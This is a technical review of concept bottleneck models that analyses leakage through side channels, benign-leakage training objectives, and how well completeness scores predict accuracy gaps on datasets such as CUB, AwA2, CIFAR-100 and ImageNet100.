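On CIFAR-100, replacing the correct superclass with a random one hardly changes the plain model's accuracy, but the penalised model's falls to 8%. A model that relied fully on the superclass would score about 4%, because a random superclass is right one time in 20 and the penalised model is right 83% of the time when given the right one. That 83% is far above the 20% that the superclass alone allows, so the side channel mostly supplies the information it should, namely which of the superclass's five classes the image shows.

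Correct concepts raised the plain model's accuracy by 12 points, while random ones lowered it by only one. The concepts probably have just enough weight to change the prediction when the top classes have similar scores. A correct superclass favours a class that often already scores near the top, whereas a random one usually favours classes that score too low to be chosen. An improvement after correction is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on its concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues recommend testing with random concepts as well.

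They also tried two methods that remove only linear correlation between the side channel and the concepts. On CIFAR-100, both models still scored 59% with random concepts, the same as the plain model. A side channel can be uncorrelated with every concept and still encode them nonlinearly.

Even with the penalty, the model is 19% accurate on CUB when given random concepts. Its accuracy should be near zero, because CUB's species profiles are complete and the side channel has nothing to add. The penalised model was also three points less accurate than the plain model on both versions of CUB before correction, and five points less accurate on the knee x-rays (67% against 72%). These earlier results don't match the claim in the 2026 paper's abstract that the method doesn't sacrifice predictive performance.

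The results for single photographs expose a problem with the definition of leakage. The model without a side channel learned its label predictor from the annotations, but it did better with its own concept predictions (47%) than with the annotations (37%), probably because the annotations are noisy. An encoder trained on many photographs of crows learns roughly how often annotators call a crow's wing black, and this average is more informative about the species than one hurried annotation. By the inequality this may count as leakage, even though the encoder's predictions arguably describe the bird more accurately than the annotations do.

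By contrast, the model in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the overlap and represents it with a multivariate normal distribution.

### The case for some leakage

Critics of leakage make two main arguments. The first is that correcting a concept value may erase hidden information and so have unpredictable effects, as with species B. The second is that if a unit labelled "black wing" also encodes other things, a person who reads the concept values can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer.

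Espinosa Zarlenga replies that banning leakage makes CBMs impractical when the concept list is incomplete. The missing information, I(Y;X|C), is by definition not in the true concepts, so a model can use it only if its bottleneck carries more than those concepts. It is therefore more useful to ask which kinds of leakage are harmless.

The proposed answer, benign leakage, divides what the model represents into a part C̄_i that changes when someone corrects concept i, and a remainder R that does not. Two conditions apply:

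- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainder contains all the label information that the true concepts lack.
- Localization: I(Y;C̄_i|everything else in the bottleneck) ≈ I(Y;C_i|the other concepts). The part that people can correct is still worth as much as the concept itself.

For example, in CIFAR-100, identifying one of the 100 classes takes 6.64 bits, and the superclass supplies 4.32 of them. Sufficiency requires the side channel to supply the other 2.32 bits. Localization requires the superclass to add 4.32 bits even when the side channel's values are already known. A side channel that encodes the class meets the sufficiency condition but fails localization, because the superclass then adds no information.

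To obtain sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss: the label loss after every concept has its correct value,

L_int = average of L_y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ).

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck for input x after full correction, and L_y is the cross-entropy. If corrections change only the concept part, the label predictor receives the true concepts and R. Its lowest possible loss is then

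H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss makes I(Y;R|C) as large as possible, which is sufficiency. The proof assumes that the label predictor can represent the best rule, which a linear predictor often can't.

The proof also assumes localization. A side channel that encodes the whole label reaches the same minimum, so L_int alone does not rule out overlap. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution available, and that using the true concepts supplied during training is simpler than encoding them again. One experiment supports this. An ordinary network trained with L_int, but with no loss for predicting concepts, became responsive to corrections, and the units used for the corrections came to track their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8% (50% is chance).

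The main experiment, mentioned earlier, compares a hybrid CBM trained with L_int to an independently trained CBM on CUB-Incomplete. The hybrid has 500 extra units in addition to the 22 concepts.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept detection (ROC-AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Top five inputs per species shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 |

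The last row compares the five inputs that each label predictor weights most heavily for a species. The 4.45 is the overlap between two independent CBMs that differ only in their random starting points. The hybrid's overlap is almost as high, although its label predictor has 522 inputs. Without L_int, the hybrid's overlap was 2.01. The hybrid also improved with corrections, so it gains almost 26 points of accuracy with essentially no loss on these measures.

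### What the measures leave out

The experiment refutes the claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections useless. It is less convincing about explanations, and Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the measures are proxies, chosen because earlier papers use them. A ROC-AUC of 93.7% shows that the named units detect their concepts, but it does not measure how much of the prediction comes from those units.

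The comparison of weights is more relevant, but it counts only the five largest, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five concepts each have a weight of 2, they add at most 10 to a species' total, while 500 other units with a weight of 0.05 can add 25. The accuracies suggest that the side channel matters a great deal, since the hybrid model is right and the independent CBM is wrong on at least 25.7% of the test images. Swapping in random concepts or calculating the Sidechannel Independence Score would directly measure the hybrid model's reliance on the side channel.

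Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a leak-free CBM has no advantage here, because with an incomplete list it can't fully explain its predictions either. But a leak-free CBM's prediction depends only on its concept values, so they fully explain why it predicted a yellow-headed blackbird, even though they can't explain why the bird is one. When that CBM is wrong, a person can trace the mistake to a concept, a weight or a gap in the list. The hybrid model's concept values give only part of the reason for its prediction, and someone reading them can't tell how large a part.

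For an application that identifies birds, a 26-point gain probably justifies a partial explanation. It may not if an auditor needs the concept list to confirm that a decision used only permitted information, because a side channel defeats that purpose even if the model responds well to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that unfamiliar data are also a legitimate concern, but regards this as a general weakness of neural networks. With the robots that had new feet, for example, the embedding model's vectors contained the missing information in a form that its label predictor could not use. When training data are scarce, a model can also memorise images through its side-channel units. On SUN, a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and about 20 images for each, Espinosa Zarlenga tried to discourage this by switching off 75% of those units at random during training.

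### The accuracy gap of a leaky model

Both sides of this dispute can agree on what leakage does to the accuracy gap. Let A_model be the accuracy of a model with leakage or a side channel, and A_closed the accuracy of a comparable model whose label predictor receives nothing beyond the concepts. Then

A_net − A_model = (A_net − A_closed) − (A_model − A_closed).

Only the first bracket depends on how much information the concepts carry about the label. The second is the accuracy that the other routes add, and in a flexible model it grows to make up for whatever the concept list leaves out. For the ordinary CBM on MPI3D, with the strict minimal CBM as the closed model, the brackets are 75.1 and 75.0 points. The gap is 0.1 points, which a complete concept list could also have produced. The same effect appears on photographs in PartImageNet, where the soft and hard CBMs use the same concept list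 but have gaps of 6 and about 67 points, respectively.

A_closed is best measured on a separate model, trained from the start with hard concepts or a strict penalty. Randomising the side channel of a finished model takes less compute but, like masking a concept, can greatly overstate the loss. On CUB's species profiles, the penalised model of Zabounidis and colleagues scored 44% with a random side channel, whereas the model trained without a side channel scored 75% from the same concepts.

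## Whether completeness predicts the accuracy gap

A CBM with no leakage and no side channel can still be less accurate than the unconstrained network for reasons unrelated to its concept list. Its label predictor may be too simple, or its encoder may predict concepts incorrectly. A completeness score can predict the accuracy gap only if the accuracy lost to these other causes is small or known.

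### Three parts of the gap

Let A_f be the accuracy that the CBM's own type of label predictor reaches when it learns from true concept values and also receives true values at test time. Adding and subtracting A_f and A\*(C) splits the gap into three parts:

A_net − A_cbm = [A_net − A\*(C)] + [A\*(C) − A_f] + [A_f − A_cbm].

The brackets are the accuracy points lost to incompleteness, restriction and detection error. Incompleteness is the accuracy still lost when the best possible rule is applied to the true concepts. Restriction is the further loss from the label predictor's form and the way it learns. Detection error is the loss from replacing the true concepts with the encoder's outputs, and it is negative when leakage makes those outputs more useful than the true concepts.

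If the numerator of the completeness score uses A\*(C), the score measures only incompleteness, as the first bracket does. If g has the same form as the label predictor, the score measures incompleteness and restriction together. Neither score includes detection error, because the version that Yeh and colleagues describe for datasets does not use a concept encoder.

The table shows the split for four models from the constructed tasks, in percentage points. The figures are calculated here from published accuracies and the values of A\*(C) derived earlier, and no paper reports them.

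| Model | Incompleteness | Restriction | Detection error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, hard CBM | −0.7 | 50.0 | −1.3 | 48.0 |
| Trigonometric, soft CBM | 23.5 | 0.0 | −23.4 | 0.1 |
| Robots, oracle list | −5.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Robots, discovered list | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

For XOR, A_f is 50%, because the logistic loss drives a linear predictor's weights to zero. For the robots, A_f is the CBM's accuracy after full correction, which is appropriate because Skirzyński and colleagues trained the label predictor on true concepts. The split between incompleteness and restriction relies on A\*(C) values calculated from the labelling rule. The sum of the two parts can be calculated from the published accuracies alone, and is −4.0 points for the oracle list and 2.3 for the discovered one. The network's accuracy is published as a whole number, 88%, so these sums could be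 off by about half a point.

Incompleteness is not the largest part of the accuracy gap in three of the four rows, and in the Trigonometric task leakage offsets its effect almost exactly. Most of the gap for the discovered list comes from detection error, even though the list lacks a concept by design. With chance at 50%, the list's completeness score is 0.97, which would suggest a gap of about one point, but the actual gap is ten.

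The score works better for comparing the two robot lists. For the discovered list, incompleteness and restriction together are 6.3 points larger, and the accuracy gap is 6.9 points larger. The two CBMs have similar detection errors, which mostly cancel in the comparison.

### True concepts against predicted ones on four datasets

The most direct evidence from photographs is in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, which covers CUB, AwA2 and the incomplete versions of both. For each dataset, the paper compares a linear classifier trained on the true concepts with several CBMs and an unconstrained network that uses the same image encoder. The unconstrained network's hidden layer has 20 more units than there are concepts, so removing concepts also makes this layer smaller.

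Restriction should be zero on these datasets even though the label predictors are linear. Every image of a species has the same concept profile, q. Suppose the predictor gives each species the weights 2q and a constant of minus the number of true concepts in q. The species whose profile is closest to the input then gets the highest total, so the predictor classifies each true profile correctly unless two species share it. The linear classifier's accuracy is therefore close to A\*(C) if training finds good weights.

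The first three columns are the published accuracies, and the others follow from them.

| Dataset | Unconstrained network | True concepts, linear classifier | Hard CBM | Incompleteness | Detection error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 100% | 69.6% | −31.4 | 30.4 | −1.0 |
| CUB-Incomplete, 22 concepts | 64.8% | 84.9% | 47.9% | −20.1 | 37.0 | 16.9 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 92.9% | 100% | 92.3% | −7.1 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
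| AwA2-Incomplete, 9 concepts | 92.5% | 76.2% | 68.2% | 16.3 | 8.0 | 24.3 |

The completeness score clearly fails to predict the accuracy gap on CUB-Incomplete. The dataset's 22 concepts give the 200 species about 170 different profiles, which corresponds to 84.9% accuracy. The network reaches 64.8%, so the completeness score is 1.31, higher than the 1.08 of the full AwA2 list. Yet the hard CBM trails the network by 17 points on CUB-Incomplete and by less than one point on AwA2.

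Completeness again predicts changes in accuracy better than levels of accuracy. Shortening the AwA2 concept list lowers accuracy by 23.8 points for the classifier on true concepts and by 24.1 points for the hard CBM. On CUB, the losses are 15.1 and 21.8 points. The shorter CUB list has less redundancy to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Much worse detection of individual concepts does not explain the extra loss, since the hard CBM's mean ROC-AUC for concepts falls only from 97.8% to 97.0%.

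The completeness score does not help predict the accuracy gap of a model that can pass extra information to its label predictor. The embedding model's gap stays between −1.9 and 0.6 points on all four datasets, while the completeness score ranges from 0.82 to 1.46. The gap of the paper's own model, which has a 20-unit side channel, stays between −3.4 and 0.7 points. On AwA2-Incomplete, the accuracy of both models is over 15 points higher than that of the linear classifier that receives the true concepts.

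### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

On the full CUB and AwA2 lists, the effects of incompleteness and detection error almost cancel. The audit of CUB by Saralajew and colleagues suggests why. They trained joint CBMs and embedding models, once with the species profiles and once with the annotations of individual photographs. They then froze each model and trained linear probes to identify the species from its concept outputs and from those outputs rounded to 0 or 1. For the embedding models, they also trained probes on the embeddings.

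| Annotations | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on concept outputs | Probe on rounded outputs | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | Joint CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | |
| Single photographs | Embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Species profiles | Joint CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | |
| Species profiles | Embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |

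With the annotations of single photographs, the true concept values support 37.5% accuracy. The joint CBM scores 21 points above that and the embedding model 30 points above it, so detection error is strongly negative for both. Much of the embedding model's additional information is in its vectors, since the probe on its concept outputs scores 15 points lower than the model itself. The joint CBM has no such vectors, and its concept outputs contain nearly all the information it uses.

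Rounding does not remove this advantage. The joint CBM's rounded outputs still allow 52.1% accuracy, so using hard concepts does not by itself keep a model's accuracy below A\*(C). The likely reason is that an encoder trained on many photographs averages out the noise in single annotations, as suggested for the CBMs of Zabounidis and colleagues.

Using the species profiles makes the encoder even more likely to work this way. Both models' predictions match the profiles on about 95% of image–concept pairs, while the annotations of the photographs match the profiles on only 82%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get so far above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image.

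Two further tests support this. The first used an encoder that computes each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, which reveals the patch behind each prediction. After training on species profiles, the patch was near the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, and the model often used the head to predict concepts about other parts. The second test blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The embedding model's probability for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than after blurring a random region, but its species prediction changed in 19% of cases.

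Saralajew and colleagues also varied how much of the image the encoder could use for each concept. With full context, a probe on the concept outputs identified 72% of the birds. This fell to 43% with 33-pixel patches, 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. They note that 43% is close to what the annotations themselves support and conclude that most of the remaining class information comes from context beyond a local patch.

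Being close to 37.5% is weak evidence for that conclusion. The model with 33-pixel patches learned from species profiles, whose true values are enough for 100% accuracy, and it detected concepts less accurately than the model with full context (90% against 96%). When it learned from single photographs, the probe's accuracy was only 25%. Smaller patches also make birds harder to recognise by any method, and neither of the paper's main comparisons includes an unconstrained network restricted to the same patch size. The audit explains how CUB models obtain their accuracy but does not measure the accuracy gap.

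### Recognising the class first

The audit suggests a better way to predict the gap when concept profiles are fixed for each class. Suppose the encoder in effect recognises the class as often as the unconstrained network does, then outputs that class's profile. The label predictor names the right class with probability A\*(C), since some classes share a profile. If the two steps are independent and lucky mistakes are ignored,

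A_cbm ≈ A_net × A\*(C),

and the gap is about A_net × (1 − A\*(C)). The completeness score instead relies on the difference A_net − A\*(C), which compares two limits but ignores the fact that a CBM is subject to both at once.

| Dataset | A_net − A\*(C) | A_net × (1 − A\*(C)) | Gap of the hard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | −31.4 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| CUB-Incomplete | −20.1 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| AwA2 | −7.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
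| AwA2-Incomplete | 16.3 | 22.0 | 24.3 |

The product comes within about two points of the gap on three of the datasets. It underestimates the gap on CUB-Incomplete by seven points because a real encoder does not always output an exact profile, and mistakes reduce accuracy more when the concept list is short. The calculation was made after the results were known and covers only four datasets, two of which are shortened versions of the other two. It would need a test on new concept lists before anyone relied on it.

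### Scoring concepts before training

Tapli and colleagues propose a measure called "goodness of concepts", which scores a list of concepts before anyone trains a CBM on it and requires no concept annotations. A vision-language model rates how well each phrase on the list matches each image. The method standardises the ratings, keeps the 100 highest for each image, converts them into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of these shares using natural logarithms.

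The score is the average entropy over all images, and lower is better. If all 100 concepts are equally active, the entropy is ln 100, or 4.61. A second version averages the ratings within each class before calculating the entropy, using the labels only for this grouping.

Tapli and colleagues used a vision-language model called SAIL to compare three concept lists. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, phrases that GPT-3 wrote for the classes scored 3.66, terms from an encyclopedia article on Roman law scored 4.50, and random strings of letters scored 4.57. These scores correspond to about 39, 90 and 96 equally active concepts.

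A low entropy means that a few concepts stand out in each image, but those concepts may not identify the class. Suppose "indoors" stands out in half the images and "outdoors" in the other half. The entropy is close to zero, but with 100 equally common classes, this distinction alone allows at most 2% accuracy. Conversely, identifying a bird may take dozens of equally active attributes, so a complete list would have a high entropy.

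Whether the measure tracks accuracy depends on the CBM. Many recent CBMs compute both their concepts and their label scores as weighted sums, so with enough concepts they can approximate a linear probe, whatever the concepts are. On ImageNet100, the linear CBMs of Tapli and colleagues exceeded 85% accuracy with both the random strings and the Roman law terms. When the researchers added a nonlinear step to the encoder, accuracy was about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. In that comparison, the list with the lower entropy produced the more accurate model.

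However, the ranking does not hold when all the lists are relevant. The next table compares four vision-language models on ImageNet100, using the GPT-3 concepts and the same ResNet-50 image encoder, on which a linear probe scored 91.3%.

| Vision-language model | Entropy of relevant concepts | CBM accuracy | Gap to the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.66 | 85.6% | 5.7 points |
| CLIP | 4.48 | 89.2% | 2.1 points |
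| SigLIP | 4.49 | 90.1% | 1.2 points |
| FLAIR | 4.55 | 87.0% | 4.3 points |

SAIL has by far the best entropy and the largest gap, and its CBMs were also the least accurate with each of the other three image encoders that Tapli and colleagues tried. They warn that entropies from different vision-language models are not comparable, but entropy also fails to predict which dataset has the larger gap when SAIL rates the concepts for both. The relevant concepts for Places365, a set of scene photographs, have a lower entropy than those for ImageNet100 (3.08 against 3.66), but the gap to the linear probe is about twice as large (11.9 points against 5.8).

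The measure also does not always separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. In the version that ignores labels, the irrelevant Roman law terms have lower entropy than the relevant concepts in 4 of 12 comparisons, all with CLIP or FLAIR, although Tapli and colleagues report a clear separation across all datasets and models. With CLIP, the Roman law terms have lower entropy even than CUB's bird attributes.

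A further experiment tested whether the measure could be used to remove bad concepts from a list that was one-quarter random strings. Random strings made up 17.9% of the concepts removed to lower the entropy and 13.7% of those removed at random. But random removal from such a list should pick about 25% random strings, so it is unclear how to interpret these percentages.

### Scores for graph networks in 2021

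The older results in *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) are useful mainly as a warning about how to compare scores. *GCExplainer* explains networks that classify graphs or the nodes within them. It sorts the nodes' activations into k clusters and treats each cluster as a concept. A decision tree then predicts the label from the concepts, and its accuracy is the completeness score.

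| Dataset | Completeness score | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 95.6% |
| BA-Community | 0.678 | 99.0% |
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 95.2% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.949 | 95.5% |
| Tree-Grid | 0.965 | 95.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 86.9% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.967 | 89.9% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.1, so the score barely predicts the network's accuracy. Subtracting one column from the other gives gaps of up to 31 points, but these don't show whether completeness predicts the gap of a CBM, because both the score and the accuracy in that subtraction come from the decision tree, and there is no separately trained CBM.

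The scores also are not adjusted for chance or the network's accuracy, so they are not comparable across datasets. By these scores, Mutagenicity, which has two classes (molecules that cause mutations and molecules that do not), appears to have better concepts than BA-Community. The order reverses under the formula of Yeh and colleagues. Mutagenicity scores 0.58 with chance at 50%, while BA-Community scores 0.60 with chance at about 21%, the share of nodes in each of the largest of its eight classes.

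The completeness score also depends on the number of clusters. On BA-Shapes, it was 0.810 with 5 clusters, 0.964 with 10 and 0.956 with 15. Magister and colleagues attribute the low score on Mutagenicity to having too few clusters. The abstract gives an average score of 0.753, but the seven scores in the paper's table average 0.891.

### One list with several gaps

A completeness score is a single number for a given concept list and reference network. If several CBMs use the same list but have very different accuracy gaps from the same network, that number cannot predict all of the gaps.

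In Alshami and colleagues' tests on Pascal-Part, the unconstrained network scored 89%. Three hard CBMs with the same concepts scored 52%, 58% and 70%, leaving gaps of 19 to 37 points. The models with soft or vector concepts scored 80% to 83%, with gaps of 6 to 9 points. All three hard models detected 96 or 97% of concepts correctly, so average concept accuracy does not explain why one is 18 points more accurate than another. Alshami and colleagues mention that hard CBMs are often difficult to optimise. The minimal CBM had the best label accuracy of all, although its concept accuracy was only 77%.

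Changing the training can have a similar effect within one design. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, soft CBMs with incomplete lists were about as accurate as those with complete lists when λ, the weight of the concept loss, was low, but they lost accuracy when it was high. Tapli and colleagues varied the encoder and the training objective on ImageNet100 while keeping the concepts fixed. With a nonlinear encoder and ordinary training, their CBM was 9.0 points less accurate than the linear probe. The gap shrank to 0.9 points with a linear encoder and an extra loss that made the CBM imitate the probe.

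### No study across many lists

No study appears to have correlated completeness scores with accuracy gaps across a large number of concept lists. Several papers measure something close to one side of the comparison:

- *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023) plots the completeness score as the most important concepts are added, using a g with 1,000 hidden units. The plot shows how many concepts are enough to approximate the original network's predictions.
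- *AnyBottle* reports each method's accuracy gap alongside explained variance, a measure of how well the concepts reconstruct the underlying image representation. It treats explained variance as a sign of the quality of the pool from which it selects concepts.
- *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes the lack of reliable measures of concept quality and proposes two. One is the area under the curve of label accuracy as people correct more groups of concepts, and the other is the average gain per corrected group. Both require a trained model, so they cannot predict its accuracy in advance.

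Verghese and colleagues used 80 lists of CUB concepts to study harmful corrections, which shows that a study of the right size is practical. For each list, researchers could find A\*(C) by counting distinct species profiles, then train a hard CBM, a soft CBM and an unconstrained network. They would need lists with a wide range of A\*(C), because a narrow range would hide a real relationship. Random lists of 50 CUB concepts may give too narrow a range, with nearly all of them distinguishing most of the species.

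Such a study should stay within one dataset or analyse each dataset separately. The unconstrained network's accuracy is used to calculate both the gap and the completeness score, so differences between easy and hard tasks could create or hide a correlation. It would be clearer to correlate A\*(C) with the CBM's accuracy directly and compare the result with the product A_net × A\*(C).

### Conditions for a useful prediction

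Completeness predicts the gap well when the CBM passes on hard concepts, the label predictor is flexible enough for the task, and the encoder detects the concepts accurately. On PartImageNet, which comes close to these conditions, the accuracy from true concepts predicts a gap of 65 points for hard CBMs, and the actual gaps are 67 to 68 points. Other losses hardly matter there because the concept list is so poor.

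When completeness is high, even a moderate detection error can be much larger than the incompleteness, as in the robot benchmark. The accuracy gap can still be predicted if the error rate for each concept is known. With the oracle list, for example, assuming that the CBM guessed the knee concepts at random was enough to predict its accuracy almost exactly.

This suggests a way to estimate a CBM's accuracy on a new task with annotated concepts before full training. The first step is to train the intended type of label predictor on the true concept values, which gives A_f and accounts for incompleteness and restriction. The second is to use a small pilot to estimate how often an encoder gets each concept wrong. The third is to corrupt the true values at those rates and measure how much accuracy the label predictor loses. The estimate is most reliable with independent training and hard concepts,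 because the label predictor then cannot adapt to the encoder's outputs.

The pilot should record whole sets of predicted concepts, not just an error rate for each concept. On the Sudoku boards, errors tended to occur together, so fewer boards had at least one wrong concept than the individual error rates would imply if errors were independent. On CUB, the encoder's mistakes depend on which species it implicitly identifies. Feeding the pilot's actual predictions to the label predictor would preserve both patterns.

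Neither completeness nor this procedure usefully predicts the gap for soft CBMs, embedding models or models with a side channel. Their accuracy depends on how much information other than the concepts reaches the label predictor, which can be determined only by training the model.
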